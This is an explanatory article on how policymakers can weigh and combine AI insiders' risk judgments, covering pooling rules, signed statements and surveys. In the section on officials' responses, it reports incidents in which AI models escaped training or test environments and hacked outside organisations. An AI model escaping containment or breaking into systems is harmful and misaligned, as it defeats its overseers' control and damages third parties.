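# How policymakers should weigh and combine insider expert opinion on AI risk

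## What policymakers ask of experts, and how judgments are combined

Expert opinion on AI risk consists of judgments by engineers, researchers and forecasters about how likely advanced AI systems are to cause serious harm and what governments should do. Much of it comes from insiders, meaning current or former employees of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their views reach governments as open letters, survey answers, numerical forecasts, testimony and long reports. Officials then have to decide how much weight to give each person's judgment, and what to do when well-informed people disagree widely.

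### Why AI policy leans on opinion

Most hazards that governments regulate leave a record, so an insurer, for example, can check a model of flood risk against past floods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes, because none has occurred, and that waiting for one would defeat the purpose of having a risk model. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of expert judgment in safety engineering, observes that major accidents happen too seldom for past statistics to be a good guide, and that expert judgment is both most necessary and most questionable in such cases.

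In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) would ideally estimate risk from past incidents or from tests that closely match real use. Because incident data are missing and such tests are impractical, they propose elicitation as one remedy. Elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining judgments, usually probabilities or ranges, from chosen experts. An analyst might ask how likely a safeguard is to fail, or how much a given model would raise an attacker's chance of completing one step of an attack.

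Even people who use expert elicitation have reservations about it. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warned against treating it as a low-cost alternative to doing the science. Jackson and colleagues think its use in AI is growing partly to compensate for weak tests, and worry that relying on it heavily shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgment. Defenders of elicitation usually cite urgency. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls formal elicitation one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence.

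Unlike in flood modelling, much of the existing evidence on AI risk is held inside companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review published in February 2026, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. On some questions, therefore, only employees can give policymakers first-hand evidence. New transparency and incident-reporting rules may give outsiders more of this information, but the review found the rules too recent to judge.

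### Facts, probabilities and recommendations

An insider can report private facts to a policymaker, estimate a probability, or recommend a course of action. The University of Cambridge's *Experts Only* summarises an argument by the ecologist William Sutherland and the risk researcher Mark Burgman that experts and policymakers should agree in advance which of these they are discussing. They say experts can help with estimates and predictions, but advice on the best course of action assumes that the two share the same values and objectives.

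An insider might report private facts, such as that a model failed a safety test in March and the company released it in April. Documents, test logs or a second witness can confirm or refute this. The number of colleagues who support the report matters little, because forty people who have all heard about the same test result add no evidence beyond that result.

A probability is harder to check. If an insider gives a 10% chance of a serious AI-enabled attack within two years and no attack comes, the forecast may have been excellent or far too high. Only a record over many questions can show which. The question also needs a fixed meaning. In Sutherland's example, two experts count diseased animals, but one includes animals that have recovered and the other leaves them out. "Catastrophe" is at least as ambiguous. California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, covers risks that could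 contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while other people use the word to mean human extinction. Averaging one expert's probability for the first with another's for the second doesn't give a meaningful estimate of either.

A recommendation combines a forecast with value judgments. Two engineers may agree that a model has a 2% chance of enabling a serious attack and still disagree about releasing it, because one gives more weight to the medical research it would speed up. Two others may both favour a delay even though one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 50%. Agreement on a policy is therefore little evidence of agreement on the risk. An official can get part of the underlying forecast by asking for conditional estimates, such as how likely the harm is if outside audits become compulsory and how likely it is if they do not. The official can then leave the trade-off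 to people with a mandate to make it.

Expert statements seldom separate reports, judgments about risk, and policy requests. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 AI company employees, reports what leading companies believe about automating AI research, claims a "real risk" without quantifying it, and makes a request to the US government. Each signature covers all three.

### Who counts as an insider

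*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter on AI risk, describes its signers as "current and former employees at frontier AI companies". Insiders are usually defined this way, by employment, which is only a rough guide to what a person knows. The definition includes recruiters as well as the researcher who ran the tests for dangerous capabilities. It also includes someone who left three years ago and knows systems that the company has since replaced. It leaves out an outside evaluator who has seen more of a new model than most of the staff.

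An insider's contribution depends on the source of their expertise. Rae and Alexander distinguish three ways in which someone might forecast better than a layperson. They might have private information. They might have domain knowledge, meaning an understanding of the causes at work. A civil engineer, for example, knows the strength of steel and also how to calculate whether a bridge will stand. Or they might have a general skill at extrapolating from past to future, which requires no inside facts or specialist training.

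Insiders stand out for their private information, and many also understand how AI systems work. Academic researchers may match them on the science but usually lack access to unreleased systems and internal results. Safety specialists study how AI systems fail or cause harm. They work both inside and outside the companies, so some are also insiders or academic researchers. Superforecasters are people selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. They are consulted for their general forecasting skill, and most have never trained a large model.

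Few people have all the expertise needed to answer a question about catastrophic risk. Estimating how much a chatbot would help a novice make a pathogen, for example, requires knowledge of both laboratory biology and AI, and participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought people with both were rare. They also thought that superforecasters could compete with specialists on some estimation tasks, but left open whether they could do so on questions this technical.

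Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgment plausibly deserves special standing only for well understood, local causal mechanisms, and that every kind of expertise is weakest where relevant history is scarce and the causes are obscure. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan likewise separates topics on which experts have a basis for prediction from topics on which no such experts exist. An insider's advantage should therefore be greatest on questions about what happened inside the company, smaller on what the next model will be able to do, and smallest on whether society will contain the damage.

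### Calibration, informativeness and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events is well calibrated if about ten occur. Rae and Alexander illustrate calibration for ranges with guesses about the number of marbles in a jar. Someone who gives many ranges, such as "between 240 and 260", with 90% confidence in each is overconfident if fewer than 90% of them contain the true number.

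A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can forecast a 30% chance every day and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day. Informativeness measures how far a judgment narrows the possibilities. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, on a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, describes a procedure that scores experts on both qualities. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which reports the results of that study, notes that the least accurate experts are typically the most informative. They give narrow ranges that miss the true value, so a confident, precise answer from an insider is not in itself a sign of knowledge.

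The Brier score puts both qualities into one number. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company will release a model by June:

- The company releases it: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- The company does not: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

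Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), uses a weather forecaster to explain why the error is squared. If the forecaster is paid in proportion to the probability given to whatever happens, one who believes rain is more than 50% likely expects to earn the most by announcing 100%. Squared error removes that incentive. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Statisticians call a score proper when, as here, forecasters do best in expectation by reporting what they believe.

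The Brier score works poorly for rare disasters. If one expert gives a disaster a 0.1% chance, another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen, their scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001. The scores differ by less than 0.0001 although the forecasts differ tenfold, and it would take hundreds of comparable questions to show who was nearer the truth. There aren't hundreds of comparable catastrophes, so analysts who want a track record must build it from other questions and assume that skill carries over.

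### Pooling several probabilities

Pooling uses a stated rule to combine several people's probabilities or ranges into one. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) describes it as useful when data are sparse, changing fast or unavailable, because statistical models may then fail while combined human forecasts can still supply a prediction. Equal weighting counts everyone's judgment the same, and performance weighting counts each person's judgment according to their measured accuracy. With either weighting, the analyst must still choose a formula for combining the judgments.

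The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people, n. The median is the middle value, or the midpoint of the two middle values if n is even. To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability into odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 10% becomes 1 to 9. The analyst then multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

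Suppose four experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%.

| Rule | Calculation | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.1 + 1 + 10 + 50) ÷ 4 | 15.3% |
| Median | midpoint of 1 and 10 | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | fourth root of (1/999 × 1/99 × 1/9 × 1/1), or odds of about 1 to 31 | 3.2% |

The highest combined estimate is almost five times the lowest, even though the experts' opinions are the same in each case. A regulator that acts on any risk above 5% would act if it used the mean or the median, though the median is only just above 5%. It would not act if it used the geometric mean.

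The results differ because the rules are sensitive to different estimates. The expert at 50% contributes 12.5 of the mean's 15.3 percentage points. If the most optimistic expert moves from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the mean hardly changes and the median doesn't change at all, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to about 0.6%. Choosing a rule therefore also means choosing whether unusually high or unusually low estimates get more influence.

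The right pooling rule depends on why the experts differ. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the conditions under which each formula gives the correct answer. The mean is correct when the experts stand for alternative cases of which only one applies. If each of four rival theories of AI development has a one-in-four chance of being true, the overall risk is the mean of their estimates, 15.3%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends the mean for someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and cannot tell whom to trust. The geometric mean of odds is exact in other cases, such as when the experts repeat the same evidence.

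Neither rule fits experts who start from the same prior probability and then each see independent evidence. Each expert's shift from that prior should then count in full, and the correct formula multiplies the shifts together. Extending the two-expert formula that Tammet and colleagues give to the four experts produces a combined probability of about 52% if they all started from 1%, and under 0.1% if they all started from 10%. The expert at 10% has seen alarming evidence if the starting point was 1%, but nothing of note if it was 10%. Insiders' evidence is rarely independent, since they read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues, but the example shows how much the combined probability can depend on the experts' starting point, which a list of their current probabilities leaves out.

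Formal theory does not settle the choice either. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* sets out three properties that a pooling rule might have, and no rule has all three:

- If all the experts agree on a probability, the pooled figure equals it.
- The pooled figure for an event depends only on the probabilities the experts give to that event.
- When new evidence arrives that everyone reads in the same way, updating each expert and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating.

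The mean has the first two properties but not the last. If new evidence doubles every expert's odds of catastrophe, updating the four forecasts and then taking their mean gives 21.8%, while updating the original mean gives 26.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 6.1% in either order. This makes it more consistent, but whether it is more accurate is an empirical question.

### Four ways of gathering opinion

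Policymakers receive expert opinion in four main forms. A signed statement is a fixed text that people endorse by adding their names, and each name counts once. A survey puts the same questions to a defined population, such as researchers who publish at major AI conferences, and reports the distribution of answers. In scored elicitation, an analyst asks a smaller group for probabilities or ranges, tests its members on questions with known answers, and can then give more weight to those who were accurate. In a written assessment, a panel sets out the evidence, the arguments and the remaining disagreements, but gives no single pooled number.

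People who favour signed letters put the most trust in credentials, because they think someone who builds these systems has seen things that others have not. Advocates of scored elicitation doubt that a job title shows any skill at forecasting, and Sutherland and Burgman agree, arguing that only a test can tell a good expert from a poor one. Survey researchers worry more about selection, because people who sign a letter may differ from colleagues who don't, though their own surveys have the same problem when most recipients do not reply. Defenders of written assessment question whether accuracy on events a few months away is any guide to accuracy about an unprecedented catastrophe, and whether any pooling rule can turn deep disagreement into a usable figure. All these groups are divided over conflicts of interest, since insiders' access makes their testimony valuable but their salaries and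 shares may bias it.

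## The case for counting insiders' signatures

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement to the US government. Supporters of signed statements treat such a list of names as evidence in itself. They argue that officials should take a warning signed by hundreds of people who work with unreleased systems more seriously than one expert's word.

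### The July 2026 statement

The text is under 160 words and opens with the signatories' hope that AI could make the future much better. They report that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. The signatories cannot predict how far this would speed up progress, but they see "a real risk" that AI becomes more capable faster than people can learn to understand or control it. They say society may therefore "need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that no tools exist for slowing the whole field together.

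The signatories ask the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would allow the world to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories do not specify what the tools would be, who would control them or what should trigger their use.

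Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that his company contributed to the wording.

The list kept growing after publication. It had 1,134 names on the first day and 1,224 the day after, when the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, urged more employees to sign. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* put the total at 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, and by 2 August it had reached 1,324, the figure given by Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. A first-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list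 shows where the signatories worked:

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Other companies | 18 | 2% |
| Total | 1,134 | 100% |

Of these people, 867 gave their names and 267 appeared as "Anonymous" beside their employer's name. The named signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as recruiters and sales staff.

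### Why signatures might count as evidence

Some signatories left comments on the *Pacing the Frontier* website about what they had seen at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Anthropic's Claude, wrote that the models do more of the coding, optimisation and experiment design every month, and that this had significantly sped up the company's progress. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, no longer writes code and instead gives high-level instructions to Claude, which runs the experiments. Matthew Rahtz of Google had evaluated AI capabilities for three years and still found the recent pace "a shock".

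The signatories work on different things at companies that compete and keep secrets from one another, so their accounts add more than they would if everyone were repeating the same internal report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning that deserved attention. A shared blind spot or commercial motive might explain agreement within one company, but it is a less convincing explanation for agreement across four, unless the whole industry shares it.

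Signing publicly can also be risky, and people seldom take risks for a view they do not hold. The US Environmental Protection Agency placed nearly 150 employees on leave and investigated them after they signed a dissent letter. It later fired some of them, and many others faced suspension (Bogardus, 2026, *Senate Democrats demand EPA rehire dissent letter signers*). Some of the 267 anonymous AI employees may have feared similar treatment. Most signatories probably ran a smaller risk, because senior executives at Anthropic and OpenAI also signed and both companies endorsed the text once it was public. Signing the July statement is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than signing the agency's dissent letter.

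Signed statements also create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose engineers at two rival companies would each accept a slowdown if the other joined in. Each group may stay silent because it expects the other to refuse. A public list of names can correct that mistake, while confidential conversations with officials would not. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, gave this as the reason for signing: once people in China, the US and the companies see that the others also want to slow down, they can begin to coordinate.

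This benefit doesn't depend on the signatories being right about the danger. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo revised several published probabilities after the statement appeared, and thezvi describes the revised forecast as substantially more optimistic about whether society will choose wisely. Kokotajlo had learned something about the politics of AI, but the signatories' willingness to cooperate doesn't show whether the technology is as dangerous as they fear.

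The last advantage is that the statement is short enough for a legislator to read in about a minute. A reader who sometimes speaks to policymakers commented under thezvi's essay that policymakers know they cannot tell what is important, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting. Even a text this short is easy to misreport, though. ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which carried a CNN story, reported that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development, when they had asked only for the means to do so.

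### The Condorcet jury theorem

The formal argument for counting heads dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

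P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), summed from k = 51 to k = 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 101. The answer is about 98%. On average 61 of the voters will be right, and chance alone seldom pulls that number down to 50. Smaller groups gain less: the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters and 75% of the time with eleven. The effect also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

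With a thousand voters the majority would be almost infallible, which makes the theorem attractive to anyone holding a long list of signatures. It rests on several assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, one of which is correct.
- Each voter is more likely than not to be right about that question.
- One voter's mistakes are unrelated to another's.
- Voters choose the answer they believe to be true.
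- The count includes the votes on both sides.

A mass statement satisfies few of these conditions. Whether the US government should support an international effort depends partly on values. Whether there is "a real risk" has no definite answer until someone specifies how large a risk must be to count as real. The 60% is also only an assumption, and working at an AI company does not establish it.

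Independence matters just as much. Suppose each of the 101 voters copies one of three equally popular commentators, and each commentator is independently right 60% of the time. The majority is then right only when at least two of the commentators are, which happens 65% of the time, so the 101 voters are no more reliable than three. Insiders at rival companies probably fall between this case and full independence, but the number of signatures doesn't show where.

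The missing votes on the other side cause a further problem. Under Condorcet's assumptions, each yes vote multiplies the odds that yes is correct by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each no vote divides them by 1.5. All the votes together therefore multiply the odds by

1.5^(yes votes − no votes)

Among equally competent voters, the weight of a vote depends only on the margin between the two sides, so a vote of 51 to 50 carries as much weight as one person's opinion. If 1,134 equally competent colleagues had voted against the statement, the first day's signatures would not have changed the odds that it was right. The organisers collected no votes against, so officials cannot work out the margin.

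At least 867 people were willing to put their names to this wording, which is enough to refute the idea that only outsiders worry about automated AI research. Because the count is only a minimum, it doesn't show how common that worry is among insiders.

### Other signed statements

The Center for AI Safety's earlier *Statement on AI Risk*, from 2023, is a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as philosophers, a congressman and the musician Grimes. The organisers labelled some signatories "AI Scientists"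 and others, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, "Other Notable Figures".

The 2023 signatories warned of extinction but proposed no particular policy, while the 2026 signatories requested a policy and did not mention extinction. The second list is larger, but the people on it endorsed a different statement. An official who added the two totals would also count Amodei and several others twice.

On 24 July 2026, four days before the employees' statement, a group of companies led by Microsoft published a letter that pushed in the opposite direction, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download and run. The companies argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that dependence on a few of them weakens competition and creates single points of failure.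 They said open models let a broad community of researchers look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent US restrictions on such models.

A person could consistently support both documents, and OpenAI did. But open weights make it harder to pace AI development, because a developer cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them, and a few leading companies would find it hard to pace a technology that anyone can copy and modify. Meta shows the tension most clearly, since it backed the open-weights letter and its chief scientist signed the employees' statement. On the day that statement appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto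 war* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg presented wide access to advanced AI as protection against control by a handful of companies and governments.

Comparing totals would not help an official choose between the two camps, because one list contains companies and the other contains people. A company's signature doesn't show how many of its staff agree.

### What officials did with the statement

Some members of Congress used the statement to support their own policies. Ted Lieu, the congressman who had signed the 2023 statement, linked it to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch", The Next Web reported. On 4 August another congressman, Gottheimer (2026), endorsed the employees' letter and mentioned its more than 1,300 signatories in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. He also cited recent incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models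 had escaped their training environments and hacked outside organisations, and concluded that AI needed "clear, mandatory rules of the road". The employees had asked for neither a kill switch nor mandatory rules.

State lawmakers made a similar request of the companies themselves. On 3 September, five sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which called for initiatives to "pace the frontier of AI development". They echoed the employees' phrase without mentioning their statement. They asked the companies to immediately set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The employees had looked to the federal government because no company would slow down alone. The lawmakers wanted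 the companies to start without waiting for governments, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

In mid-September, ten U.S. House members from both parties urged House leaders to take up legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) connects their letter to companies' disclosures about models that had escaped test environments. The state lawmakers had pointed to similar incidents. The best-known incident, in which OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, became public a week before the employees' statement, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. But both groups of lawmakers justified their letters by what AI systems had done, not by the number of worried employees.

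The White House was the most important audience, and its position was mixed. According to Axios, Altman said in July that OpenAI had talked to officials there about the need to pace AI. But in September President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and later that month he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as Gold reported in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026). One commenter under thezvi's essay had expected the statement to have little influence in Washington. The commenter argued that employees have leverage over their own managers, as OpenAI's staff showed when they pressed the board to bring Altman back, but that physicists who signed a letter opposing nuclear weapons had little political influence, even though they had built the technology.

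### What a signature leaves out

Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* published comments with their signatures, and the comments show how differently they understood the text. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace of AI development was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown in the near future, or even an indefinite ban.

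They also disagreed about government. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, while John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted what governments might do with the technology. An anonymous OpenAI employee wanted an effort tied to no single country, but had signed a request to the US government. Lauren Deason of Meta asked for much more clarity about what the ability to pace AI would mean.

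A signature also doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks a disaster is. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, considered good outcomes the most likely. An anonymous Google employee favoured caution "even if the risk is very low". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's pursuit of smarter-than-human AI "insane and suicidal". These three people would probably have given very different probabilities of disaster, but each counts as one signature on the list.

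Some of this vagueness was deliberate, according to thezvi, who supports the statement and thinks the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objects to the vagueness. He suspects readers will take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while some signatories mean machines that replace humanity. The number of signatures therefore depends partly on the wording, since a milder statement might have attracted more names and a blunter one fewer, without any employee changing their mind about the risk.

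About 94% of the first-day signatories also left no comment, so an official cannot tell whether they had seen alarming test results, read the same news as everyone else or followed a colleague they trust. Adding more signatures without reasons does not answer the objections that The Next Web collected on the day of publication. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if US companies slowed down, and Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said the companies "could just stop". A good plan for verifying a slowdown in China might answer Catalini's question.

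Finally, the list does not show how many insiders declined to sign. By Andrew Trask's rough count, which thezvi quotes, the signatories at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made up about 4% of the three companies' staff at the end of the first day. Some of the other 96% presumably disagreed, but others may never have seen the statement, thought it too weak or worried about their jobs, so they should not all be counted as votes against. To find out how many belong in each group, someone would have to ask all of them, or a random sample, the same questions and record every answer.

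## The case for surveying a defined population of experts

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). A survey like this also counts the researchers who disagreed, whom a list of signatures leaves out. To interpret the result, officials need to know who was asked, how many answered and the exact wording of the questions.

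Supporters of surveys want organisers to settle and publish all of this, including the response rate, which is the share of invited people who reply. Someone who considers the danger negligible can say so, and that answer counts as much as one from someone who is frightened. Respondents can usually answer in confidence, so they risk less than people who sign an open letter.

Surveys of experts on AI risk date back to at least the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working on or close to machine intelligence. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial" (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

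### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the series, said the 2024 results were still to come (Grace, *FAQ*). The 2023 answers remain the usual reference. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) used them as the human benchmark for estimates from 241 language models.

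For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tried to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They reached about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. To encourage replies, they announced the survey in advance, offered $50 and sent several reminders. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The final version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025.

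Everyone who completed the survey met two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. One concerned "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The other came in three versions, which the organisers assigned at random:

| What the respondent had to estimate | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction | 5% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
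| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% |

The medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. On the broadest version of the extinction question, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

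Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Repeating the same questions also shows how fast opinion changes. In 2016 the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061. That date had moved only to 2060 in the 2022 survey, but it moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey. An official who quotes the 2023 figures in late 2026 may therefore be describing views that many respondents no longer hold.

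### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, posted March 2026) seems to contradict these results. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers fell under existential risk. Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Responsible AI UK summarised the result in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as showing that human extinction is not what worries AI researchers.

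That summary goes too far. Imagine 100 researchers who all put the chance of extinction at 5% and consider a flood of AI misinformation nearly certain. Their median estimate for extinction would be 5%, but if asked for their greatest worry, 97 might name misinformation and three extinction, with everyone answering both questions truthfully. Someone may also think extinction only 1% likely and still worry about it more than anything else.

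Open questions also favour whatever comes to mind first, while asking for a probability of extinction suggests the idea to people who may never have considered it. The open format is therefore better for learning what researchers would raise unprompted, but it gives no information about how likely they consider the dangers they don't mention.

The 3.4% depends partly on how O'Donovan and colleagues drew their categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, although the AI Impacts questions cover permanent disempowerment and loss of control. An answer could fall into up to three categories, so these three categories together account for between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers. The upper end would nearly match misinformation, at 8.8%. Some people in the alignment category had more ordinary failures in mind, so the share of answers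 about catastrophic worries is probably below 8.4%.

The two groups of researchers are more alike than the headlines suggest. More than half of the AI Impacts respondents thought each of six scenarios warranted "substantial" or "extreme" concern, including false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. In the 2026 paper, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. An official who wants to know which problems researchers would tackle first should look at the open answers. The probabilities are more relevant to deciding whether a catastrophe is likely enough to justify precautions, provided that they mean what they appear to mean.

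### How wording changes the answers

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that experts' forecasts about AI are consistent. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years.

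Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although the question was only about what was feasible. The gap was more than sixty years in both 2016 and 2022, so it is not an accident of one sample.

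The question format affected the answers even when the event was the same. Half of the respondents received fixed years and gave probabilities, such as the chance of machines surpassing humans within 20 years. The others received fixed probabilities and gave years. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues did not know which was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. The published date of 2047 therefore depends partly on that choice.

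The extinction questions have a similar problem. Extinction caused by a failure to control AI is one form of extinction caused by AI, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median was 10% for the narrower event and 5% for the broader one. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* had already described this result as odd a year earlier. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. Naming a specific cause doubled the median, apparently by making the danger easier to imagine.

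Grace discusses a much larger effect, found in a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues. They told people how unlikely some other events are, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, then asked them to give the probability of extinction as "1 in X" instead of a percentage. The answers were nearly a million times lower. A drop of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million. The people in that experiment were not the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey, and Grace thinks it is unclear whether highly quantitative people would respond the same way. Because the study added examples as well as changing the format, either could have lowered the answers.

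Grace gives two further reasons to think that the researchers' 5% does not stand for a much smaller number. A person who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. And if careful thought about small probabilities lowered people's estimates so much, researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI should have given lower figures than the rest, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. These are good arguments against a simple rounding error, but a researcher who writes 5% might still write 1% or 10% if the question looked slightly different, and the control question suggests that many would.

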